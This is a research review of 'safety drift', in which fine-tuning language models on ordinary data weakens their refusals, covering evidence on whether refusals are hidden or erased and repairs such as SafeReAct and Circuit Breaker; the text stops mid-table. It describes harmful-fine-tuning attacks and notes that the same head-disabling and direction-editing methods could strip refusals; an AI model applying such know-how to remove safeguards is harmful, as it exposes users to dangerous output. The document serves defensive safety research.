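# Restoring Refusals in Fine-Tuned Language Models, and How the Same Methods Can Be Misused

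## How further training weakens a model's refusals

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Companies and researchers use it to turn a general chatbot into a medical assistant, a coding tool or a system that writes out long chains of reasoning. It often makes the model answer harmful requests that it previously refused, even when the new data contained nothing harmful. Researchers call this safety drift. They have proposed dozens of ways to prevent or reverse it, and several of these restore refusals by making a small change to the finished model, without repeating its safety training. However, knowing how to strengthen refusals may also help someone remove them.

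### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model learns to refuse requests mostly in the later stages of its training. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, including harmful ones, but it does not consistently follow or refuse instructions. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. Many also add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's responses to favour some kinds of output over others.

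A model can learn to refuse from little data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 hostile questions that Anthropic had collected and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write safe responses, most of them refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose training set. Adding a few hundred pairs, about 3% of the data, made a LLaMA model substantially safer with little loss of performance on standard benchmarks. With too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Any attempt to restore lost refusals can also cause this problem, called over-refusal.

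### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector through thousands of units, or neurons. The numbers the model computes as it processes text are its activations. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations change with the text, so a repair can either edit the weights once or adjust the activations each time the model runs.

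Fine-tuning edits the weights. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change, training looks for the Δθ that minimises

Σ −log p(response | prompt; θ + Δθ),

summed over all examples in the new data set. In words, it makes the example responses more probable. Nothing in the formula refers to refusals unless the data set happens to contain some. A change that improves medical answers and weakens refusals on the way scores just as well as one that leaves refusals alone.

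In full fine-tuning, Δθ contains as many numbers as the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs much less memory and is used in many of the experiments on safety drift. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so the output for an input x becomes W₀x + BAx. The inner dimension of B and A, called the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one configuration, each new task required storing only a 35-megabyte file, called a LoRA adapter, instead of a 350-gigabyte copy of the model. Developers can merge an adapter into the weights and later subtract it.

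### The first demonstration with harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that ordinary training data can weaken refusals. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and change its weights. They trained each model for one epoch, or a single pass through the data, on either Alpaca or Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

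GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly. The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave almost no harmful answers at the start, but its rate rose to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. A third data set, which teaches a model to converse about images, raised Llama's rate from 0% to 18.8%.

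Deliberate attacks did far more damage. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst class of answer to 91.8% of the test instructions, and an attack with ten examples cost less than $0.20. An attacker removes refusals on purpose, but a school that fine-tunes a tutoring assistant has no reason to suspect that the assistant has lost them. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, pointed out in a policy brief on the findings that developers were increasingly allowing this kind of customisation.

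Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but additional epochs did not steadily weaken them further. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with training for harmlessness. They also tried mixing refusals into the new data. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 gave a rate of 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

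Later evidence counts against general forgetting as the explanation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 chat model had an attack success rate of 75.4% after full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples. Two versions with safety training, which had answered none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning, reached 85.7% and 59.6%. Two other learned abilities, measured with science questions and news material, declined much less, so refusal seems unusually easy to disturb.

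### How large the losses are

The broadest controlled measurements come from Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which presents the SafeTune software library. They fine-tuned four recent open-weight chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data each, which gave 16 combinations of model and domain. Every run used one epoch and a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the attention matrices only. They measured each model's refusal rate on seven benchmarks of 200 to 1,290 prompts each, some direct and some adversarial, and averaged the seven rates. The table shows the starting averages and the changes in percentage points; a dash marks a combination they did not include.

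| Model | Refusal rate before | Math | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before, and the other, Gemma trained on math, did not change. Math training lowered refusal rates by 0 to 5.6 points across the models. Code training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 64.5 points, to 13.6%, but left Qwen3-4B's almost unchanged. A developer therefore cannot predict the loss from the subject of the training data, and has to measure it on the fine-tuned model.

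Each figure comes from one run with one random seed. A gap of 64.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 2.8 and 4.6 may be. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since the HarmBench judge is a trained model and the AdvBench judge only checks whether a response opens with a typical refusal phrase.

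Seth and colleagues studied this problem in two models trained for more ordinary uses. They trained a Llama-3.2-3B clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam benchmark barely changed (52.5% before, 50.6% after), but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, which a team that checked only medical accuracy would have missed. The other model was a credit-risk assistant trained on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points, but on adversarial prompts about fair lending it fell from an already low 8.3% to zero. The share of its responses containing justifications that appealed to protected attributes, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

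Training on routine customer-service records can also weaken a model's refusals. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* covers open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. On SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when customers' personal information remained in the training data.

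### Fine-tuned models already in circulation

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used models fine-tuned for medicine and law and versions that they had adapted under controlled conditions. They found large changes in measured safety, with models frequently improving on some tests and getting worse on others. They object to the common practice of testing only the original model and assuming that the result applies to everything built on it.

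*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller comparison of 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain, and only seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. The models' makers chose their own data and training methods, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment and does not contradict the losses in the SafeTune measurements. It does show that not every specialised model is less safe than its parent.

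Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers a model's rate of harmful responses sometimes depends on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math problems lowered its harmful rate substantially on SORRY-Bench but raised it on part of another benchmark, BeaverTails. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, sometimes drastically, but a single benchmark does not reliably show whether it has done so in a particular model.

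### Why developers want a repair without full retraining

The direct remedy is to run safety training again on the fine-tuned model, but this takes a lot of computing and can undo the purpose of the fine-tuning. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) discusses reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Two such models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in a standard jailbreak test. To address this problem, another group had built SafeChain, a data set of more than 50,000 harmful prompts and safe answers in the style of a reasoning model. According to Li and colleagues, training on SafeChain requires heavy computing and usually makes the model clearly worse at its original abilities.

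Suitable data is hard to find. Safe answers have to be reliable, and they should also resemble what the model would naturally write, because Li and colleagues argue that answers in an unfamiliar style can hinder realignment. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues knew of no instruction-tuning data set made for safety, so they produced their own examples of refusals. In the existing data sets, malicious questions were often paired with generic answers instead of reasonable refusals.

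A developer can repeat the fine-tuning with safeguards in place, but this requires the original training data and, Seth and colleagues estimate, hours of computing. Someone who has downloaded a finished medical model usually doesn't have that data. Editing the weights directly can take seconds, though it requires reference models for comparison, such as the version from before the fine-tuning.

Lighter repairs assume that fine-tuning hides a model's refusals without erasing them, as Li and colleagues argue. If so, a small intervention might be enough to restore them. One test of a repair is how many harmful requests the model then refuses, including disguised ones. But a model that refuses everything would pass that test, so the repaired model must also answer harmless requests and keep the skill it learned in fine-tuning.

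Seth and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use techniques for restoring refusals, including weight arithmetic, to weaken a model's safety on purpose, and their licence forbids that use. If a small change can bring back refusals because they were only hidden, a small change might, for the same reason, bring back harmful knowledge that developers have trained a model not to reveal.

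## Whether lost refusals are hidden or erased

The lighter repairs assume that the model's ability to refuse survives fine-tuning in a hidden form. If fine-tuning has instead overwritten the weights that produced refusals, a developer has to teach the model to refuse again.

### What each explanation predicts

If fine-tuning only hides refusals, a small intervention that carries no new information about what to refuse should bring them back, even for kinds of request not used to design it. The model's activations should also still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Weakening whatever fine-tuning strengthened should also restore refusals, while an equal amount of random damage should not.

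If fine-tuning erases refusals, small interventions should fail or work only on requests similar to the examples they use, and the internal signals should be faint or missing. A mixture is also possible, where fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise a harmful request but damages the step from recognition to refusal.

Some results that look like reactivation have other explanations. A model that follows instructions will decline some requests if the prompt tells it to, whether or not it ever had safety training. Models can also learn to refuse quickly, as Bianchi and colleagues showed with a few hundred examples. A good test would try the same intervention on a similar model that never had safety training. If the intervention works equally well there, it has not reactivated anything.

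### Safety prompts bring back some refusals

Li and colleagues ran their diagnostic experiments on two reasoning models, R1-8B and R1-7B. DeepSeek made these by distillation, training a Llama and a Qwen model on reasoning text written by its larger model, R1. The first experiment changed only the input, not the weights, using three methods. Self-Remind adds an instruction to answer responsibly. ICD puts examples of refused requests before the question. PAT adds a string of text that its developers optimised in advance to resist jailbreaks. The table gives the harmful rate on two sets of harmful requests, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, and the accuracy on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K.

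| Model | Prompt | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | None | 33% | 29% | 88% |
| R1-8B | ICD | 17% | 1% | 77% |
| R1-8B | PAT | 19% | 21% | 81% |
| R1-8B | Self-Remind | 27% | 13% | 75% |
| R1-7B | None | 45% | 29% | 92% |
| R1-7B | ICD | 23% | 1% | 81% |
| R1-7B | PAT | 29% | 11% | 87% |
| R1-7B | Self-Remind | 34% | 17% | 83% |

Every prompt lowered both the rate of harmful answers and maths accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that the safety mechanisms had survived, and that reasoning and refusal might compete. The recovery was partial, since even the best prompt left about half of the harmful answers on JailbreakBench. They did not repeat the runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

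These results are weak evidence that an old mechanism survived. ICD demonstrates how to refuse and Self-Remind adds an instruction to be careful, so ordinary instruction-following could explain much of the improvement. The two models may also have had no earlier safety training to uncover. Li and colleagues refer to the models' "original safety mechanisms", but elsewhere they say the R1-distilled series was not trained from safety-aligned models. If that description is right, the refusals may come from the pretraining text or from R1's own answers. OpenThinker-7B, another reasoning model in their paper, started from a safety-trained Qwen model and would have been a cleaner test, but the diagnostics did not include it.

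### Pruning the weights tied to reasoning

Li and colleagues then tested directly whether reasoning masks refusal. They pruned the models, which means setting chosen weights to zero, and measured the harmful rate again. To choose the weights they used an importance score from earlier work on compressing models:

S = |W| · ‖X‖₂

Here |W| is the size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and ‖X‖₂ measures how large that weight's input is across a data set. ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared input values at every token. If the input is 3 at one token and 4 at another, ‖X‖₂ is 5, and a weight of −0.8 scores 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. A large weight whose input is always near zero scores low, and removing it would hardly change the output.

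A weight's score depends on the data, so a weight can matter for reasoning but not for safety. Li and colleagues scored all the weights on S1K, a set of reasoning problems, and selected the top 40%. They scored them again on safety data built from AdvBench and selected the top 30%. They then pruned the top reasoning weights that were not also among the top safety weights. The invented example below applies this rule to ten weights.

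| Weight | Size | Input, reasoning | Score, reasoning | Input, safety | Score, safety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 5 | **4.5** | 4 | **3.6** | kept |
| B | 0.8 | 5 | **4.0** | 1 | 0.8 | pruned |
| C | 0.5 | 6 | **3.0** | 2 | 1.0 | pruned |
| D | 0.7 | 4 | **2.8** | 5 | **3.5** | kept |
| E | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 5 | **3.0** | kept |
| F | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 3 | 1.2 | kept |
| G | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.6 | kept |
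| H | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.4 | kept |
| I | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.5 | kept |
| J | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 7 | 0.7 | kept |

Bold type marks the top four scores for reasoning (A, B, C and D) and the top three for safety (A, D and E). A and D are in both groups, so the rule keeps them and removes only B and C.

Pruning by this rule clearly lowered the harmful rates of both models on both benchmarks, while pruning a random 20% of the weights left them roughly unchanged. Li and colleagues took this as support for the view that refusals are masked rather than erased. They then used the pruned models as training targets in SafeReAct, their method of repairing the original models with a short training run.

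The pruning rule in the main experiment spares the weights that score highest on safety data, whereas the random control prunes them as often as any others. The main experiment's better result may therefore come from sparing safety weights, removing reasoning weights, or both. A control that pruned at random but spared the same safety weights would separate these effects. The two experiments may also have pruned different amounts, because the rule can remove 10% to 40% of the weights, depending on how much the safety and reasoning weights overlap.

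Harmful output from a reasoning model is often a long, detailed answer. A model that can no longer sustain a long chain of steps may fail to produce usable instructions, and a judge would count its short or garbled output as safe. Li and colleagues report only harmful rates for the pruned models, not their maths accuracy or whether their text was still coherent. They also chose the 40% and 30% thresholds based on safety on JailbreakBench and drew the safety data from AdvBench, so neither benchmark was an independent test.

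### Switching the reasoning off

Reasoning can also be removed without damaging any weights. Users of Qwen3 models can turn the written reasoning on or off, and *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two modes in four models. GPT-4.1 scored the responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful rate, reasoning on | Harmful rate, reasoning off | Maths accuracy, on | Maths accuracy, off |
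|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% | 35.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% | 43.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% | 42.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% | 42.1% | 41.7% |

The weights are identical in both modes, so these models can refuse some requests that they answer after reasoning. In the last row, the harmful rate fell by almost half while maths accuracy hardly changed, so the safer behaviour in that model did not come from a general loss of ability. But nobody had fine-tuned refusals out of these models. The results show that reasoning can suppress refusal within one set of weights, but they don't show that refusals survive later training.

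Yan and colleagues also found that the length of the reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. They fine-tuned eight models on two versions of long maths solutions, one containing shortcuts, such as confirming a first answer without checking it, and one with the shortcuts edited out. The two versions were similar in length, but harmful rates rose in all eight models after training with the shortcuts and fell in five after training without them. Training on the same maths texts with a copying task in place of the reasoning had almost no effect (−0.05 points, against +5.27 with the reasoning).

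### The refusal cliff

If a model still recognises harmful requests, there should be some trace of this in its activations while it reasons. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for one with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Theirs computes

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the vector of activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They called the output the refusal score. The training examples were harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had answered, and the probe read the activations at the last token before the answer. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

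Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In models that did badly on safety tests, the probe's score rose as the reasoning went on and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning just before the answer, and they named this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff. When the researchers cut a model's reasoning short and forced it to answer, the cliff shrank and refusals increased.

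The closing text is almost the same in every response, so the drop must come from information that attention heads carry over from earlier tokens. To find these heads, the researchers isolated each head's contribution to the residual stream at the cliff from those of the other heads in its layer, then ran the probe on the result. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed the score strongly towards compliance. Before any intervention, the two distilled models had attack success rates of 32.0% and 31.2% on JailbreakBench, and 19.0% and 38.0% on WildJailbreak, which uses disguised requests. Disabling the 3% of heads that most suppressed refusal, by multiplying their output by zero, brought the rates below 10%.

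This is the best evidence so far for hidden refusals. Disabling heads only removes something from the model and teaches it nothing about which requests to refuse, yet its actual responses change. The evidence has limits, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge. Each head may serve several purposes, so disabling it can harm other abilities, and language models partly compensate for missing components. Disabling many heads can make the generated text break down completely, so they disabled at most 3% of heads when generating responses. They measured general reasoning ability after a later round of fine-tuning, not after disabling the heads.

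It is less certain that the probe detects an intention to refuse. Its refusal examples were all harmful requests and its other examples were all harmless, so it could reach high accuracy by detecting harmfulness alone. The high score during the reasoning may only mean that the model represents the request as harmful.

Yan and colleagues found similar evidence with a probe. To keep harmfulness constant, they used only harmful requests and compared those that Qwen3-4B refused with those it answered. With reasoning on, the two groups overlapped throughout the reasoning, but a separate probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at every stage. The two studies used different models and probes, but together they suggest that recognition of harm persists through the reasoning, while a settled decision to refuse may not exist during it.

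Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned the distilled models on the 700 examples with the steepest cliffs, out of about 40,000. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0% and 3.0%. Such quick recovery could mean the refusals were only hidden, but it could also mean the models learned to refuse again.

### Refusal heads and shared neurons

Yan and colleagues found attention heads in Qwen3-4B that support refusal. When a user turns reasoning off, the model's input contains an empty space where the reasoning would go. On harmful requests, these heads attend strongly to that space as the model begins its answer. With reasoning on, they attend to the word that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Removing these heads lowered the probe's refusal signal more than removing random heads did. Most of the influential heads are in the lower layers, whereas the suppressing heads that Yin and colleagues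 found are in the deeper ones. Removing a head can therefore restore or weaken refusals, depending on the head.

After fine-tuning on reasoning problems, these heads still shifted their attention towards the empty space, but refused and answered requests became harder to tell apart in the model's activations. Part of the mechanism remained, but the signal it should produce had weakened, which doesn't fully support either explanation.

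Evidence from feed-forward neurons suggests that fine-tuning does some real damage to refusals. Yan and colleagues paired each harmful request with a reworded version that made refusal more certain, then selected the neurons whose activations rose most with the rewording. Setting these neurons to zero raised the harmful rate by an average of 13.3 points, while setting random neurons to zero lowered it by 2.2 points. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut maths accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 points for random neurons. The neurons that support refusal therefore also help with maths, so training that adjusts them for maths can directly disturb refusals.

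To track this during training, Yan and colleagues combined two measurements on the refusal-related neurons. The first, δ_safe, is how much their activations shrink on harmful requests, and the second, δ_math, is how much they grow on maths problems. The combined score is

RAS = 2 · δ_safe · δ_math / (δ_safe + δ_math),

which is high only when both changes are large. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful answers. The average over four models was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for the same score on random neurons. One of the four, Phi3.5-Mini, reached only 0.30, and eight checkpoints per model is a small sample.

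### Whether safety has a separate place in the model

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for a hidden mechanism, in the sense of a separate part of the model that fine-tuning covers up, and did not find one.

They began with the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its base model. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits that difference into directions ranked by size. The largest directions span a subspace, which seemed the most likely place for safety to be stored. The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers and measured what share of each weight change fell inside the subspace. That share was no larger for harmful training than for maths training. Keeping only the part of the maths change inside the subspace improved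 maths more than keeping an equally large random part, and doing the same with the harmful change likewise made the models more harmful. The directions therefore had a strong effect on both maths and harmfulness and were not specific to safety.

Next the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data, at 20% of the total, and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting weight change. In the largest model, Qwen-2.5 7B, training on this mix raised maths accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.30 to 1.96. As they removed more of the weight change, both figures moved back towards their starting values. Removing the candidate safety directions had no clear advantage over removing random ones.

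Two further comparisons measured how far two subspaces overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In the weights, the largest overlap was between maths training and harmful training, although one might expect alignment and harmful training to change the same parts because they push safety in opposite directions. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for harmless maths prompts.

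This counts against the idea of a self-contained safety module and makes it less plausible that a masking layer could be cleanly removed. It does not show that refusals disappear. It is also compatible with the probe results, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise. Harmful and harmless requests can use the same main directions in a model while a simple classifier still tells them apart. Similarly, two clouds of points on the left and right of a sheet of paper lie in the same plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, but a single line can separate them.

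### How far fine-tuning moves the refusal geometry

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked the internal signal for refusal while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They described this signal as a cone, a bundle of several directions in the residual stream that together produce refusals. As training went on, the activations on harmful requests aligned less with the original cone and became weaker along it. When the researchers re-estimated the cone from the fine-tuned model, it had moved from its original position. They concluded that training had displaced the cone itself, not merely stopped the model from using it.

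The measurements come from a deliberate attack in which training on ten harmful examples raised the success rate on AdvBench to 70.5%. They show that fine-tuning can displace refusal geometry, but they are weaker evidence of what training on medical or legal data would do. The same result from harmless training data would be strong evidence of erasure.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on harmless data for three tasks in turn (code, German summaries and science questions). At each stage they extracted the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. To measure how much refusals still depended on this direction, they removed it from the activations and counted how many refusals disappeared. The table gives averages over three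 task orders.

| Measurement | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to original direction | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Length of the direction | 2.77 | 2.43 | 2.89 | 2.08 |
| Share of harmful prompts refused | 97% | 64% | 72% | 15% |
| Change in refusals when the direction is removed | −69% | −65% | −42% | +29% |

In Llama, the direction rotated by about 27 degrees and became 12% shorter, but the remaining refusals depended on it almost as much as before. We would expect this if the refusal mechanism survives but too few requests trigger it. In Mistral, the direction rotated by about 43 degrees and became 28% shorter. Removing it no longer reduced refusals, so there was little sign that the extracted direction still controlled them. Refusals rose by 29% when it was removed, but this is probably noise, because with 60 prompts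 and a refusal rate of 15%, the increase is only two or three responses.

In another condition of the same experiments, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples, 350 of them refusals, into the training for each task. Both models then refused nearly all harmful requests, with attack success rates of 1.0% for Mistral and 1.2% for Llama. However, their refusal directions had rotated even further from the originals than after training without the safety examples. In Llama, removing the extracted direction eliminated only 6% of refusals. Refusal in that model no longer depended much on its original direction, although another layer or direction might account for it. A repaired model can therefore refuse reliably through a partly new mechanism, so its behaviour alone does not show that the repair recovered a hidden original one.

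### What "dormant" can fairly mean

"Dormant" is most defensible as a description of how easily refusals come back. In this sense, a model's refusals are dormant if a small intervention, with little or no instruction about what to refuse, restores them for a wide range of unfamiliar requests, and if the same intervention does much less for a comparable model without safety training. None of the experiments above includes this comparison. Disabling attention heads comes closest to meeting the rest of the definition, because it adds no examples or instructions.

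Refusals can be dormant in this sense even if the original mechanism is damaged. The reasoning models still seem to recognize harmful requests well, and the weak point is the step from recognition to refusal. In Llama after harmless fine-tuning, the old refusal direction is still mostly effective. In Mistral, the evidence points more towards real damage, and a repair might have to rebuild part of the mechanism. A fall in a model's refusal rate is not enough to show whether its refusals are dormant, so this has to be tested in each model.

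## Restoring refusals with a brief training run

Several groups have restored refusals by fine-tuning the damaged model again for a few minutes or a few hundred steps. This takes far less data and computing than a full repair. It still changes the weights, so whoever does it needs either the weights or access to a paid fine-tuning service.

### How SafeReAct works

SafeReAct, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, starts with the pruned copy of the model described above. That copy refuses more often, but pruning may have damaged its reasoning, so SafeReAct trains the unpruned model to process harmful requests as the copy does.

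At each step, the pruned copy receives a harmful request from HarmBench, followed by the sentence "Remember you should not generate any harmful or misleading content." The model in training receives the same request without that sentence. The method compares the two models' activations at every fifth layer (layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 in R1-8B) and adjusts rank-16 LoRA adapters to make the activations more similar. The comparison uses only the prompts, so nobody has to write or collect answers.

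The first loss, which measures how far apart the two models are, is

L_align = Σᵢ ‖M_newⁱ(x_harm) − M_safeⁱ(x_harm + suffix)‖.

Here M_newⁱ is the output of layer i in the model being trained, M_safeⁱ is the output of the same layer in the pruned copy, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. As in the pruning score, the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. Because the model reads from left to right, the suffix can change the target only at tokens that come after it, such as the marker that opens the model's answer.

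Training on this loss alone could damage the skill the model learned in fine-tuning. A second loss uses ordinary examples of that skill and penalises any departure from the fine-tuned model M as it was before the repair:

L_retain = Σᵢ ‖M_newⁱ(x_retain) − Mⁱ(x_retain)‖.

For the reasoning models, the ordinary examples came from LIMO, a set of about 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. For the medical model, they came from its own training data. The total loss at step t of T is

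L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_align + α(t/2T) · L_retain.

At the start, t is 0, so the two weights are α and 0. At the end, t equals T, so both weights are α/2. Li and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these values over a run of 300 steps:

| Step | Weight on matching the safe copy | Weight on keeping the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 5 | 5 |

Starting the second loss's weight at zero does no harm, because a new LoRA adapter normally changes nothing until training begins. At step 0 the model is identical to M, so the second loss is zero whatever its weight. The weight then grows as the model has more time to drift.

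The run used a batch size of 16 and fitted on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Results varied little with α. For values from 2 to 20, the harmful rate on JailbreakBench stayed at 0% or 1%, while GSM8K accuracy ranged from 84% to 87% for R1-8B and from 86% to 91% for R1-7B. Both models scored best in maths at α = 10, the value used in the main experiments. Li and colleagues recommend choosing α for each new model by checking the model's skill on a validation set.

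### Two earlier methods for comparison

SafeReAct takes its schedule and much of its design from Circuit Breaker, the method that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built to protect models that already refuse. Circuit Breaker also trains LoRA adapters and also has a loss for preserving ordinary behaviour. Its other loss works in the opposite way to SafeReAct's. It feeds the model harmful answers and pushes the resulting activations away from what they were:

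L_break = max(0, cos(M(x), M_new(x))).

The cosine is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations until they are at right angles to the original ones. It stops there because the loss uses the maximum of the cosine and 0, so turning them further doesn't lower it. The loss doesn't specify what the new activations should be, so a model that starts on a harmful answer tends to break off into incoherent text.

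This worked well on the models it was designed for. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. On a Mistral model with weaker refusals, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took the more conventional route of training on written answers. They first tested 12 reasoning models and found that none was safe on both direct and disguised requests. R1-8B, for instance, gave safe responses to 46.6% of the direct ones. They then fine-tuned two models on the SafeChain data and reported that both became safer and kept their performance on six maths and coding benchmarks.

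### Results on reasoning models

Li and colleagues applied all three methods to four reasoning models. They used the same adapter settings and layers for Circuit Breaker and SafeReAct. For SafeChain, they trained adapters on every linear module and included reasoning problems to preserve the models' skill. SafeChain required more than ten times as much training as either of the other methods. They used Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, to judge the responses. MATH-500 is a harder maths test than GSM8K.

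| Model | Repair | JailbreakBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | GSM8K (correct) | MATH-500 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | None | 33% | 29% | 88% | 81% |
| R1-8B | Circuit Breaker | 2% | 5% | 85% | 79% |
| R1-8B | SafeChain | 27% | 8% | 63% | 66% |
| R1-8B | SafeReAct | 0% | 1% | 87% | 80% |
| R1-7B | None | 45% | 29% | 92% | 83% |
| R1-7B | Circuit Breaker | 47% | 40% | 92% | 82% |
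| R1-7B | SafeChain | 8% | 5% | 71% | 70% |
| R1-7B | SafeReAct | 1% | 0% | 91% | 81% |
| OpenThinker-7B | None | 43% | 28% | 93% | 78% |
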